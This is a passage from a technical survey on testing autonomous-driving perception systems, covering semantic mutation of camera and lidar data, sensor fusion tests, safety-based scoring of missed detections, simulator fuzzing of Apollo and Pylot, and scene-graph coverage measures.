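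A control edit can help here too. The tester removes a recorded car, simulates the same car in the same place and runs the detector again. If the detector's output changes, the simulation is probably the cause.

Mutations also do less damage when they keep as much of the recording as possible. *LiDAR-EDIT* (Ho, Thach and Zhu, 2025) changes the number, types and positions of the objects in a real scan and preserves the background.

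### Tests for lidar alone

Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum applied semantic mutation to lidar in *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems* (2023). Like semImFuzz, the camera tool that two of them had built earlier, their tool starts from recorded data and produces the expected answer automatically. Each mutation must preserve certain properties of a realistic scan, which the researchers call realism invariants, while creating scenes that are rare in existing datasets.

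They generated more than 50,000 tests for five lidar perception systems, found errors that could have had real consequences on the road, and report a low rate of false alarms. If that rate is lower than semImFuzz's, one likely reason is that a laser scan contains distances, which semImFuzz lacked. The tool and versions of all five systems are public, so other testers can repeat the experiment or add mutation operators.

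Guo, Feng and Chen built *LiRTest* in 2022 to test three-dimensional object detectors, which output boxes with a length, width, height and heading. It uses weather effects and affine transformations, a class that includes rotating, moving and scaling. The required relation depends on the change, because fog leaves the correct boxes in place while a rotation turns them with the points. If a tester rotates the whole scan by 10 degrees around the sensor, a car that was 20 metres straight ahead should appear 19.7 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side.

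Rotating the whole scan around the sensor's vertical axis is safe because it preserves every distance, and therefore the point density and the shadows. Moving or enlarging a single car changes both, so the tool has to calculate new points.

Another tool from that year, *TauLiM* (2022), adds objects because existing datasets contain too few objects and object types. It finds the road by fitting a flat plane to the points. *MultiTest* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a plane can include pavements and the strip between carriageways, so the tool may put cars there.

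### Putting the same car in the picture and the scan

Many driving systems fuse camera and lidar data. If a tester adds one car to the photograph and another to the scan, the sensors contradict each other. For example, the photograph might show the car at the size it would have at 20 metres, while the scan puts it at 40 metres. Even if the two are centred on each other in the picture, the more distant car covers only a quarter of the nearer one's area, so their IoU is 0.25. A detector that fails on this input may be responding reasonably to contradictory evidence.

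MultiTest, the tool that Gao and colleagues built, avoids this by placing one three-dimensional model of a car and calculating what each sensor would record:

1. A segmentation network labels the road points in the scan, and the tool builds a surface from them. It picks a position and heading on that surface and rejects it if the car would touch anything already there.
2. The tool traces each lidar beam to the first point where it hits the car. It then drops a few points at random and adds a little noise, as a real sensor would.
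3. It converts the car's position to the camera's coordinates, using the known positions of the two sensors, and draws the car with the graphics program Blender. A neural network adjusts the colours to suit the photograph.
4. It deletes the lidar points that the car hides and covers only those pixels that show something further away.

The metamorphic relation is stricter than the one in MetaOD, which ignored the inserted object. If P is the detector, m the original pair of photograph and scan, m′ the edited pair and o the box of the added car, the relation is

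P(m′) = P(m) ∪ {o}

The detector must find the new car and everything it found before. As in MetaOD, average precision measures the agreement, so the boxes need not be identical. Gao and colleagues also exclude from scoring any object that is more than 90% hidden. The pedestrian behind the car in the example above is about 71% hidden and would still count, even though only six of the pedestrian's points remain.

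The tool looks for difficult positions instead of accepting the first one that fits. It scores each edited scene on misses, ghosts and badly placed boxes, with misses given half the total weight. Closer misses count more. If the lidar's range is 100 metres, a missed car at 20 metres adds 0.8 to the score for misses and one at 80 metres adds 0.2. Ghosts count more when they are close and the detector is confident. If an added car raises the scene's score, the tool keeps it and tries to add another, up to three in all.

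### How realistic the combined scenes were

Gao and colleagues compared MultiTest with simpler ways of adding cars, using 200 seeds from KITTI, a driving dataset with matching photographs and scans. They scored the photographs with the Fréchet Inception Distance and the scans with a similar measure, and lower values are better for both. To measure agreement between the sensors, they projected each added car's lidar box into the photograph and calculated its IoU with the car's box there, where 1 is a perfect match.

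| How the car was added | Distance from real photographs | Distance from real scans | Agreement between sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, random position | 106 | 148 | 0.31 |
| Copied, position on the road | 108 | 116 | 0.30 |
| Simulated, random position | 91 | 111 | 0.83 |
| Simulated, position on the road (MultiTest) | 87 | 89 | 0.82 |
| MetaOD for the photograph, TauLiM for the scan | 66 | 134 | 0.01 |

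In the last row, the cars in the photograph and the scan hardly overlap, which is why testers can't just run a camera tool and a lidar tool side by side. The photographs in that row look the most realistic, partly because MetaOD adds only one car. MultiTest scores slightly better, at 63, when it also adds only one.

Each score also misses some flaws. Placing copied cars on the road instead of at random made the scans more realistic but barely changed the photographs' score. The sensors agreed just as well when simulated cars were placed at random, because a car floating in the air can appear in the same place in both sensors' data. A tester therefore needs to check separately that the car's position makes sense.

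Sixteen people with at least a master's degree in computer science or software engineering also ranked the results for 20 seeds. They preferred MultiTest to the other three combinations of copying, simulation and placement when judging the photographs, the scans and how well the two matched, and the differences were statistically significant. However, the ranking only compares the four combinations, so it doesn't show how many of the scenes people would accept as realistic. The raters also didn't separately review the failures, where bad edits tend to be more common, and only seven raters had more than two years' experience in autonomous driving.

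The method is also biased towards quieter streets. In a trial with 50 seeds and ten attempts per car, the tool added a first car that raised the score in 70% to 92% of the scenes, depending on the detector, but reached six cars in only 12% to 30%. Busy city roads often had no room for more cars, although another car may cause the most trouble there.

### What the combined tests found

Gao and colleagues tested five object detectors: three that use both lidar and the camera, one that uses only lidar, and one that uses only the camera. The table gives the results for three-dimensional boxes, which the camera-only detector does not produce. "Random" tests use the first valid position, and "guided" tests use the search described above. The drop is the number of percentage points by which average precision falls compared with the unedited data.

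| Detector | How it uses the sensors | Drop, random | Drop, guided | Misses, random | Misses, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | Mixes camera and lidar features inside the network | 0.5 | 10.3 | 31 | 49 |
| CLOCs | Merges the outputs of a camera branch and a lidar branch | 5.8 | 22.6 | 90 | 153 |
| FConv | Uses boxes from the camera to select lidar points | 20.3 | 32.3 | 135 | 178 |
| Second | Lidar only | 9.2 | 26.0 | 34 | 51 |

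All four had scored between 89 and 90.5 on the ordinary KITTI benchmark, so the benchmark did not reveal these differences. FConv had the highest benchmark score and lost the most in both kinds of test.

About two thirds of FConv's extra errors were misses. It missed 135 and 178 cars with MultiTest, compared with between 12 and 23 with the simpler tools (MetaOD, TauLiM or both together). It also placed 83 and 86 boxes badly with MultiTest, compared with between 15 and 19 with the simpler tools. Its ghosts stayed between 60 and 89 whichever tool made the tests, and many of them may already have been there on the unedited seeds. The counts include every error on the edited scenes, so a tester would need to subtract the errors on the seed to find those the added car caused.

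A car counts as missed only if no predicted box touches it. A box that touches the car but has an IoU of 0.5 or less counts as a location error. Three-dimensional boxes fall to that limit at smaller offsets than flat ones. When a box of the right size is shifted by 15% of its size along each axis, its IoU is about 0.57 if it is flat, which passes, but about 0.44 if it is three-dimensional, which fails.

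Guidance raised the average drop from 9.0 to 22.8 points. Guided search is therefore good for finding failures but poor for comparing detectors, because it adapts its tests to each one. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the detectors would fail in traffic.

### When vehicles share their sensor data

Some systems also combine data from several vehicles, so that one car can detect a pedestrian whom only another car's sensors pick up. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* tests these systems by adding and deleting objects. The tester has to work out the geometry separately for each vehicle. If one lidar is 20 metres behind an added car and another is 40 metres behind it, the car's rear should return about 277 points in the first lidar's scan and 69 in the second's, and the car casts a different shadow in each.

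The shadows affect the expected answer. If an added van hides a cyclist from the first vehicle but not from the second, the combined system should still report the cyclist. A tester who used only the first vehicle's view would delete the cyclist from the expected answer and record a correct detection as a ghost.

Position errors also matter more. If one vehicle's estimate of its heading is wrong by half a degree, everything it reports at 40 metres shifts sideways by about 35 cm. A mutation tool that assumes perfect positions will produce cleaner data than such a system receives on the road.

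### Whether a second sensor cures the misses of the first

Cameras record colour and texture but not depth, while lidar measures distance and works in the dark. One sensor might therefore detect what the other misses, but how well this works depends on how the system combines their data.

If two sensors each miss 10% of cars independently, a system that reports every car found by either sensor misses 1%. A system that reports only cars found by both misses 19%, though it also removes most false detections. In practice the misses are not independent, because a distant or half-hidden car is difficult for both sensors, so the first system would miss more than 1%.

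FConv's design makes the lidar even less able to compensate for the camera's misses. The network looks for cars only among the lidar points that lie within a box found in the photograph. If the camera part misses a car, the network never examines that car's points, however clear they are. This may be why it missed so many of the added cars, although Gao and colleagues did not test this.

In the random tests, EPNet and CLOCs lost less average precision than the lidar-only detector, and FConv lost more. On flat boxes in the photograph, the camera-only detector lost 21.0 points, more than any of the three fused detectors (1.9 for EPNet, 6.2 for CLOCs and 16.9 for FConv). However, CLOCs missed 90 cars in three dimensions, while the lidar-only detector missed 34. Part of that gap may arise because Gao and colleagues counted only detections with a confidence above 0.5, which penalises a detector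 that often gives correct boxes low scores. Average precision is less sensitive to this. The results support using two sensors, but a tester can't assume that a fused detector will find every car that a detector using either sensor alone would have found.

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated faults such as damage or dirt on one sensor. Their test system, Apollo, processes camera and lidar data with separate networks and then combines the results. They modelled 16 kinds of camera fault, including a cracked lens and a camera misaligned by a bumpy road, and a further set of lidar faults.

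The scene itself stays the same in these tests, so they are not semantic mutations. Raindrops on the lens, for instance, change a pixel's brightness from I to

(1 − L) × I + L × (t × I + (1 − t) × n)

where L marks whether a streak of water covers the pixel, t is how transparent the streak is and n is random noise. With a brightness of 200, a transparency of 0.7 and noise of 10, a covered pixel falls to 143. An uncovered one stays at 200.

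Tian and colleagues ran each simulated drive with and without the fault, to separate accidents the fault caused from those that would have happened anyway. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising tests, to search for settings that made Apollo drive unsafely. The search found safety violations that the faults caused even with the second sensor. More than 60% of these violations also occurred when the researchers repeated the tests with a real Apollo vehicle.

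These results show that fusion does not fully protect a car from a faulty sensor. They don't show how much fusion helps, because they compare Apollo with and without a fault, rather than with a car that has only one sensor. Fusion can also add errors that a camera working alone would not have. A lidar turned by one degree places a pedestrian at 40 metres about 70 cm to one side of where the camera does, and the system may then report two people or reject both detections. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work that found errors in the fusion step, so a tester should record each sensor's separate output, where the system provides one, as well as the combined result.

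## Deciding which misdetections are unsafe

Mutation tests can produce thousands of errors, and developers need to know which ones could hurt someone. A drop in accuracy is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a segmentation network labels a building that fills an eighth of the picture as "wall". Its accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points, which is an extreme error by the cut-offs in Woodlief and colleagues' camera test, but the car would avoid a wall just as it would a building. If the network labels a child as "road", the drop can be too small to count as an error in that test.

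Object detector scores such as precision and recall don't account for how dangerous a missed object is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene with nine objects. A detector found five of them and reported none that weren't there, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. It missed a cyclist, and because hitting a cyclist would probably be fatal, the paper's proposed safety score for the scene is zero. Precision and recall would have been the same if the detector had found the cyclist and missed a distant car instead.

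### How late a detection can be

The danger of a miss depends largely on whether the car can still stop. If v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and a its braking deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v² ÷ 2a

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², it covers 6.9 metres before it starts to brake and 13.8 metres while braking, so it needs about 21 metres to stop. Each second of late detection adds about 14 metres. The table shows what happens if the car first detects a child standing in its path at various distances.

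| Distance at detection | Braking needed to stop in time | Impact speed when braking at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.9 m/s² | No impact |
| 30 m | 4.2 m/s² | No impact |
| 20 m | 7.4 m/s² | 11 km/h |
| 15 m | 12.0 m/s² | 32 km/h |
| 10 m | 31.6 m/s² | 44 km/h |

The car takes just over a second to get from 30 metres to 15. If the perception module misses the child during that second, a fairly gentle stop becomes a collision at 32 km/h. If the child is 25 metres away, the margin is 0.3 seconds, or three frames at ten frames per second. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 31 metres and there is no margin.

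### What to ask about a miss

To decide whether missing an object is unsafe, a tester needs to know where the object is, how close it is, how many frames the system misses it for, and whether another sensor detects it.

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. They score a miss by the hardest braking it would have required at any moment. The calculation is like the one above but also accounts for the other vehicle's movement. They tested it on three detectors using recorded driving from the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

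Many of the remaining errors were probably harmless too. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that the score rated as critical were outside the test car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. The score includes any object that could reach the car by accelerating or swerving, regardless of lanes. A stricter version, which assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are, counted 47 serious misses instead of 2,946. But it would also exclude a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road. Kaul and colleagues suggest using a map to narrow down which objects count.

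A short miss can cause a crash even after the object is detected again. In highway simulations from *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds, and the car behind crashed in 27.3% of runs. These crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds late. Uber's software in the Tempe crash had a similar fault, discarding an object's history whenever its label changed.

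Duration matters for ghosts as well. Kaul and colleagues score each ghost by multiplying its duration by the average braking it would require. A ghost that lasted 12 seconds and required 1.46 m/s² scores 17.5 m/s of unnecessary slowing, while one that lasted 1.5 seconds and required 6.4 m/s² scores about 9.5 m/s. The first would waste more time, but the second could be more dangerous, because hard braking gives the driver behind less time to react. The score can also exceed any realistic loss of speed. The highest value in the study is 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is possible only because the recorded car never braked for the ghost.

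When one sensor misses a pedestrian, another sensor makes up for it only if the system's combined list of objects still includes the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop.

### Mutating scenes in a simulator

These calculations estimate how a car would have to respond, while a simulator can show how it actually responds, because the complete system drives in closed loop. Simulation also avoids many of the problems of editing recordings. The tester changes the list of objects in the scene, and the simulator produces matching camera and lidar data along with the correct detections.

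*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) uses this approach to test Baidu's Apollo 7.0. The tool, SimsV, has six mutation operators, which add an obstacle, remove one, swap the positions of two, move one by a metre, change the speed of one or turn one by 90 degrees. SimsV starts from ten scenes, each with one random obstacle, and keeps mutating those that score well on a chosen measure, such as the number of obstacles Apollo misses.

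The researchers ran 1,200 rounds of five seconds each, some with one type of sensor and some with both camera and lidar. They measured the recall in each frame and the "perception rate", the share of frames in which Apollo detected a particular obstacle. In one set of 300 rounds with both sensors, the median recall was 0.6, so in half of the rounds Apollo missed at least 40% of the obstacles on average. (The paper mistakenly gives this as six out of ten.) The median perception rate was 0.8 for vehicles but only 0.3 for pedestrians. In many rounds Apollo never detected any of the pedestrians.

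A perception rate does not show how misses are spread over time. If Apollo misses a pedestrian in every other frame, each gap lasts a tenth of a second. If it detects the pedestrian for 2.5 seconds and then misses them for 2.5 seconds, the rate is still 50%, but a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres during the gap. The length of the longest gap and the distance at which it occurs would therefore be more useful than the rate for judging danger.

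Pham and colleagues then selected rounds with missed or ghost objects close to the car's path and let them run for up to 45 seconds. They report that 11 rounds ended badly, although the cases they list add up to 13: eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four wrong destinations. They continued only selected rounds, so 11 in 1,200 is not a failure rate.

In one collision, Apollo turned left and hit a deer that it had never detected. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of ordinary height, Apollo did not crash. In another collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that accounted for them. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path that did not. Over the four seconds before the crash, it detected the pedestrian in only 45% of frames. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, too late for the car to stop.

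Other cases also involved the planning software. According to Apollo's documentation, the car plans around a pedestrian it detects more than 15 metres away, and stops if it detects one closer than that on its path. A car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop within 15 metres. In the four cases that ended at the wrong destination, Apollo detected the pedestrian late, slowed down and then followed them instead of waiting for them to cross. In one case, it drove onto the pavement. Either a better detector or a better planner might have prevented these failures.

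The results come from simulated sensors in one small neighbourhood. Apollo normally also uses radar, which the simulator could not provide, so a real Apollo car might have detected some obstacles the simulated one missed.

### Finding out which module caused a crash

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for crashes caused by a single module. It varies the weather and the routes and speeds of other vehicles. To find perception failures, it favours scenes in which the car comes close to a collision and the perception module makes larger errors than the other modules. It attributes a crash to perception if only the perception module had an error in the half second before the crash.

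MoDitector tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. In four traffic situations, with three hours of testing per run, it found an average of 55.3 crashes that it attributed to perception, compared with 18.3 for the best of three other search methods. An error in a car's position can be as dangerous as failing to detect the car. In one crash, Pylot placed the other cars too far to the left during a turn, kept accelerating as if it had enough room, and hit one of them.

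The formula for perception error has two weaknesses. If d is an object's distance, D the range within which the tool counts objects and N the number of detected objects, the error is

1 − (1/N) × sum of [(D − d)/D × IoU]

with one term for each detected object. Because N counts only detected objects, a missed pedestrian does not directly increase the error. The weighting by distance can also penalise a perfect detector. With a range of 100 metres, perfect boxes on cars at 10 and 95 metres give an error of 1 − (0.9 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525, and MoDitector counts anything above 0.5 as a fault.

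A second test provides better evidence. The researchers reran the crashes and replaced Pylot's detections with the correct boxes from the first perception error onward. This prevented 89.2% of the crashes. In the rest, the later modules made unsafe decisions even with correct information. A tester can run the same test on any crash that follows a mutation. If the car still crashes with correct detections, retraining the detector is unlikely to be enough.

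### Changing the perception output directly

A tester can also start with correct detections, delete or move one, and see whether the car still drives safely. This requires no image editing and shows which errors the rest of the system can tolerate.

Before building MoDitector, Wang and colleagues randomly enlarged, shrank or shifted every detected box in 100 drives that had gone well. On average, 3% of the drives failed with changes of up to 10%, and 19% failed with changes of up to 50%, although the second figure varied from 9% to 29% between the three repetitions. Small errors in box size or position therefore seldom caused failures in these drives, but the experiment did not include deleted objects.

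Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared a wider range of errors in 18,356 simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. The car had to find a gap between five vehicles with right of way, which could reach 54 km/h. In about half of the runs, the researchers left the perception output alone. In the others, they set the simulator to introduce one kind of error:

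| Error in the perception output | Significantly higher odds of collision? |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | Yes |
| Everything within a blind region is missing | Yes |
| A vehicle that does not exist appears | Yes |
| All positions are rotated around the car | Yes |
| The information arrives late | Yes |
| Distances to the intersection are too long or too short | No, but vehicles came closer |

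The delays were only about 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, but at 54 km/h a delay of 0.6 seconds makes a vehicle appear about 9 metres behind its true position. The result for ghosts suggests that they should not be treated as a mere nuisance. However, the results apply to one intersection and one control program, and the researchers chose the types and frequencies of error themselves. A real detector may seldom make some of these errors. *EMPERROR* (2024) addresses this problem by training a model to imitate a particular detector's mistakes, then searching for plausible mistakes that would lead the planner into danger.

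### Taking the mutations from a hazard analysis

*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, June 2026) proposed choosing such errors systematically. The method is closer to classical mutation testing than to semantic mutation, because it creates faulty versions of the driving system and checks whether a set of test scenarios exposes them. But it puts the faults in the messages between modules instead of in the program code. For example, it could delete an obstacle from the perception output between the second and third seconds of a drive.

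The mutations come from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. An engineer would:

1. State what the car must never do, such as hit the vehicle ahead.
2. List the control actions that could lead to it, such as keeping speed when the car should brake.
3. Look for causes, such as missing information about the vehicle ahead.
4. Turn each cause into a mutation operator, in this case one that deletes the vehicle ahead from the perception output.

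Shin distinguishes two ways a test can kill a mutant. The test "weakly kills" the mutant if the fault changes the car's steering, throttle or brakes without making the drive unsafe, such as when the car brakes slightly later but still stops in time. It "strongly kills" the mutant if the fault makes the car break a safety rule that it obeyed without the fault, such as by hitting the vehicle ahead.

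If a fault doesn't change the controls in any test, Shin suggests treating it as harmless by design. This could hide the gaps that the method is meant to find. If every scenario takes place on an empty road, deleting the vehicle ahead has no effect, but that doesn't make the deletion safe. A tester would first have to check that the deleted object was present and close enough to matter.

The paper is a proposal and contains no trial. It lists several unsolved problems. One is that simulators can give slightly different results when they repeat the same drive, so a small change in steering may not come from the fault. Nascimento and colleagues showed in an experiment that perception output can be changed on a large scale, but they did not derive their errors from STPA or use them to judge a set of tests.

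### Disturbing the sensors of a real car

A simulator can only approximate a real car's sensors, delays and steering. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco altered live sensor data while a Volkswagen Passat drove along a public street. They used 72 perturbations, 41 for camera images (42 according to the results section) and 31 for lidar. Most were corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and missing points.

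Neither of the two systems tested contains a learned object detector. One is a camera-based steering network modelled on DAVE-2. The other, Autoware Mini, uses geometric rules to group nearby lidar points into boxes, which it passes to a planner.

The street was 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. The experiment had three stages:

1. The team altered a 128-second recording of the street and compared each system's output with its output on the original.
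2. They replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to check that the alterations were fast enough. The limit was 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a laser scan. Five camera perturbations and 11 lidar perturbations were too slow.
3. They applied the remaining perturbations while the car drove parts of the street at 20 km/h. They began with the highest severity and reduced it after each failure.

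The results table shows that 15 of the 36 camera perturbations driven on the street caused a failure at some severity, as did 16 of the 20 lidar perturbations. The steering network's failures included steering wildly at the start and turning too sharply. Most lidar failures were collisions with obstacles such as parked cars. Some perturbations that had looked mild on the recording caused failures, while some that had looked serious caused none.

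| Perturbation | Effect on the recording | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the camera image | Average steering error 0.80 | Completed at the highest severity |
| Objects laid over the image | Average steering error 0.25 | Failed at the three highest severities |
| High-pass filter, which keeps mainly edges | Average steering error 0.10 | Collision at the highest severity, after 96% of the route |
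| Lidar points removed at random | 74% of detections kept | Completed at the highest severity |
| Impulse noise in the lidar points | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three severities |

The steering error is the mean squared difference from the network's original commands, averaged over the severity levels. The share of detections is also an average.

To measure how well errors on the recording predicted failures in the drives, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with failure rate was 0.56 for the steering network's average error and 0.40 for the lidar system's lost detections. Errors in the position of lidar boxes had a correlation of only 0.19 with failures, which could be due to chance.

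The worst cases matched even less well. Counting each severity separately, none of the five camera perturbations with the largest steering errors was among the five with the highest failure rates. For lost lidar detections, two of the five matched. These overlaps are weaker evidence than the correlations because the team appears to have done only one drive for each perturbation at each severity. Every failure rate would then be either zero or 100%, so many cases would tie for the highest rate and the choice of the top five would be partly arbitrary.

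Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that brief misses explain many of the lidar failures. They saw parked cars disappear from the output and reappear a few frames later, which could keep the planner from settling on a path. At 20 km/h, the car needs about 5 metres to stop under the assumptions used earlier. The lidar produces five scans a second, so the car travels 3.3 metres during three missed scans. On drives without a failure, the system kept at least 94% of its detections of vehicles within 5 metres. But the researchers did not report this figure for the failed drives, where it would have been most useful for testing their explanation.

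### How far the finding carries over to semantic mutations

A perturbation such as noise affects every frame and leaves the contents of the scene unchanged, whereas a semantic mutation might add one van that the detector misses only from certain angles. The correlations of 0.56 and 0.40 therefore can't serve as estimates for semantic mutation tests, especially because they come from one street and two systems without a learned detector. The experiment's object overlays and black rectangles come closest to adding something to the scene, but the car's correct path did not change to match them.

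The main reason for the mismatch does carry over to a detector that misses an added van. A test on recorded frames averages errors that may matter only at one bend, and it cannot show how one steering mistake changes the next image. The tester learns even less from a single mutated photograph, which cannot show how long the miss would last.

An earlier simulator study, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025), shows how easily a comparison of this kind can mislead. Sharpening the images left a segmentation network's average IoU at 0.66. It reduced the share of drives that a steering network completed from 100% to 60% in one simulator, but the steering network still completed 94% in another. These are two different networks, so the segmentation network's IoU is not a prediction of how well the steering network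 drives.

Some offline scores predict driving performance better than others. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 object detectors in a complete driving system in CARLA. The nuScenes Detection Score correlated more strongly with driving performance than average precision did. For end-to-end driving models, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between simulated driving performance and the distance from a recorded path, but a newer composite score had a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its own safety score for detectors against the collision rate in simulation. All three studies compare different models, though, and a score that ranks models well may still be poor at identifying a single model's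 most dangerous error.

Repeating the Passat experiment with semantic mutations would require faster tools. Woodlief and colleagues' camera tool took about 0.6 seconds to add a car to one image, roughly 18 times the limit for live driving. The added car would also have to keep the right size and position from frame to frame as the real car moved.

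## Judging whether enough has been tested

A tool that makes a mutant in under a second can always produce more tests, so the tester has to decide when to stop. Four questions help with that decision, and their order matters because a calculated failure rate means little while the search is still finding new kinds of failure.

1. Has the search stopped finding new kinds of failure?
2. Which types of scene do the tests cover?
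3. Would the tests reveal a worse detector?
4. What failure rate can the tester rule out?

### New kinds of failure

A thousand failures may all come from one weakness, so the tester first sorts the real failures into kinds. Useful criteria are the mutation operator, the object affected, the type of error and the rough distance. One kind would be missed pedestrians beside an added van, 20 to 40 metres away.

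A method known as the Good–Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of failures

If a tester has 200 failures and 30 kinds have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be a new kind is 30/200, or 15%. If 10 kinds have occurred only once among 1,000 failures, it is 1%. The estimate holds only if the tester keeps choosing seeds and mutations in the same way.

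The semImFuzz camera test was still finding new failures at 150,000 mutants. When a search stops finding new failures, its operators may be unable to produce any more. For example, repainting cars will never show whether a detector still reports a car that has been removed. Before moving on, the tester should try another operator and a fresh set of seeds.

### Turning scenes into graphs

To find out which scenes the tests cover, the tester needs a way to decide when two pictures show the same type of scene. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *S3C*, proposed using scene graphs. A scene graph has a node for each object and a labelled link for each relation between two objects, such as "in front of" or "is in this lane". Toledo (2025), in *SD4AS*, a doctoral dissertation, describes the method in four steps:

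1. A program called a scene graph generator turns each image into a graph.
2. A second program removes details that don't matter, such as the numbers that distinguish "car 0" from "car 1".
3. The tool puts two images in the same class if their graphs have the same nodes and links.
4. It divides the number of classes in the dataset by the number of possible classes.

The last step is easiest for a narrow requirement. Suppose a rule applies whenever there is a car in the nearest lane to the left, and the graphs sort distance into five bands. Each band either contains a car or doesn't, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 31 without the one that has no car. Toledo's simulated dataset contained 26 of the 31, a coverage of 84%.

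The dataset covered only 20 of 242 combinations for a truck ahead. It covered none of the 24 in which the left lane is empty and a vehicle is very close ahead, partly because the simulator's autopilot stays back from the vehicle in front. A tester could fill such gaps by adding a truck close in front of the car. Even 50,000 mutants with repainted cars would add no coverage, because these graphs don't record a car's colour.

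### What scene coverage reveals about failures

The S3C evaluation used 46,006 camera images from four towns in the CARLA simulator. The system under test was a steering network, not an object detector. It failed on an image if its steering angle differed from the simulator autopilot's by more than 5 degrees, which happened on 362 of 9,197 test images.

If scene classes are useful, many failures should be in classes absent from the network's training data. The team measured this for "novel" failures, those in classes with no failures among the training images.

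| What the graph contains | Scene classes | Novel failures in classes absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 305 | 2.9% |
| Objects and their relations | 8,821 | 47% |
| Objects, relations and lanes | 9,532 | 38% |
| Objects and the road in 2.5-metre pieces | 22,987 | 63% |

*PhysCov* (2023), an earlier method by Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, groups lidar data by the space the car could reach. It scored 35% when the team set it to produce a similar number of classes.

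These percentages look better than they are, because smaller classes automatically raise them. If every image had its own class, the score would be 100%. It is fairer to compare the failures with test images in general. In the version with objects, relations and lanes, 6,450 images (14%) were the only members of their class. If the team split the data at random, slightly more than 14% of all test images would belong to classes absent from training. Of the 362 failures, 101 (28%) did. So the failure rate in these unfamiliar classes was roughly twice the rate for all test images, which makes coverage a useful guide to where to test next.

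But the other 72% of the failures were in classes that the training images did cover. So passing one test in a class is weak evidence that the system can handle that class.

The images were also spread very unevenly across classes. A quarter showed an empty single-lane road, and the ten largest classes contained more than half of all images. About one in seven further images would still show a new class, according to the Good–Turing estimate. The share is probably higher for a new drive, because the simulator recorded five images a second and consecutive images often look alike.

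Single images also don't show how a scene develops. Grouping images by the last ten frames (two seconds) raised the figure from 38% to 62%, but almost doubled the number of classes to 18,591.

### Scene graphs from real photographs

In the simulator, the team could build the graphs from exact positions. With real photographs, a generator has to recognise the objects first, so it can make the same mistakes as the perception module. If it misses a pedestrian, the tester may conclude that the tests contain no scene with a pedestrian in that position. Toledo reports a check of the generator RoadScene2Vec on 15 images. Nine graphs were correct, one had a single error and five had several.

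Such errors also make datasets harder to compare. RoadScene2Vec sorted 522,434 highway images from one dataset into 27,837 classes, and the 5,000 Cityscapes images into 4,902. Cityscapes probably has more classes for its size because city streets are more varied, but Toledo suspects that low resolution also kept the generator from finding objects in some datasets. A tester who mutates labelled seeds can avoid part of this problem by building the graphs from the labels, if the dataset also records distances.

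Few open-source generators are easy to use without adaptation, because the important features of a scene depend on the task, according to *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026). There is also no agreed level of coverage at which to stop testing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work on scenario testing that found no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. Still, there is some evidence that coverage is worth increasing. In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2023) found that their measures of diversity and coverage correlated strongly with the number of bugs that tests exposed in simulated driving.

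### Whether the tests would reveal a worse detector

A set of tests can cover many scenes and still be too easy. A tester can check for this by damaging the detector on purpose and seeing whether its outputs on those tests change. This applies classical mutation testing to neural networks. The mutants here are altered copies of the detector, and the images stay the same.

*UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces mutation testing through earlier work. DeepMutation and DeepMutation++ put faults into neural networks, and DeepCrime added 35 kinds of fault based on real ones. Jahangirova and Tonella proposed counting a faulty copy of a network as killed only if its output differs from the original's by more than chance would explain. Shin's proposal for driving systems instead puts the faults in the messages between modules.

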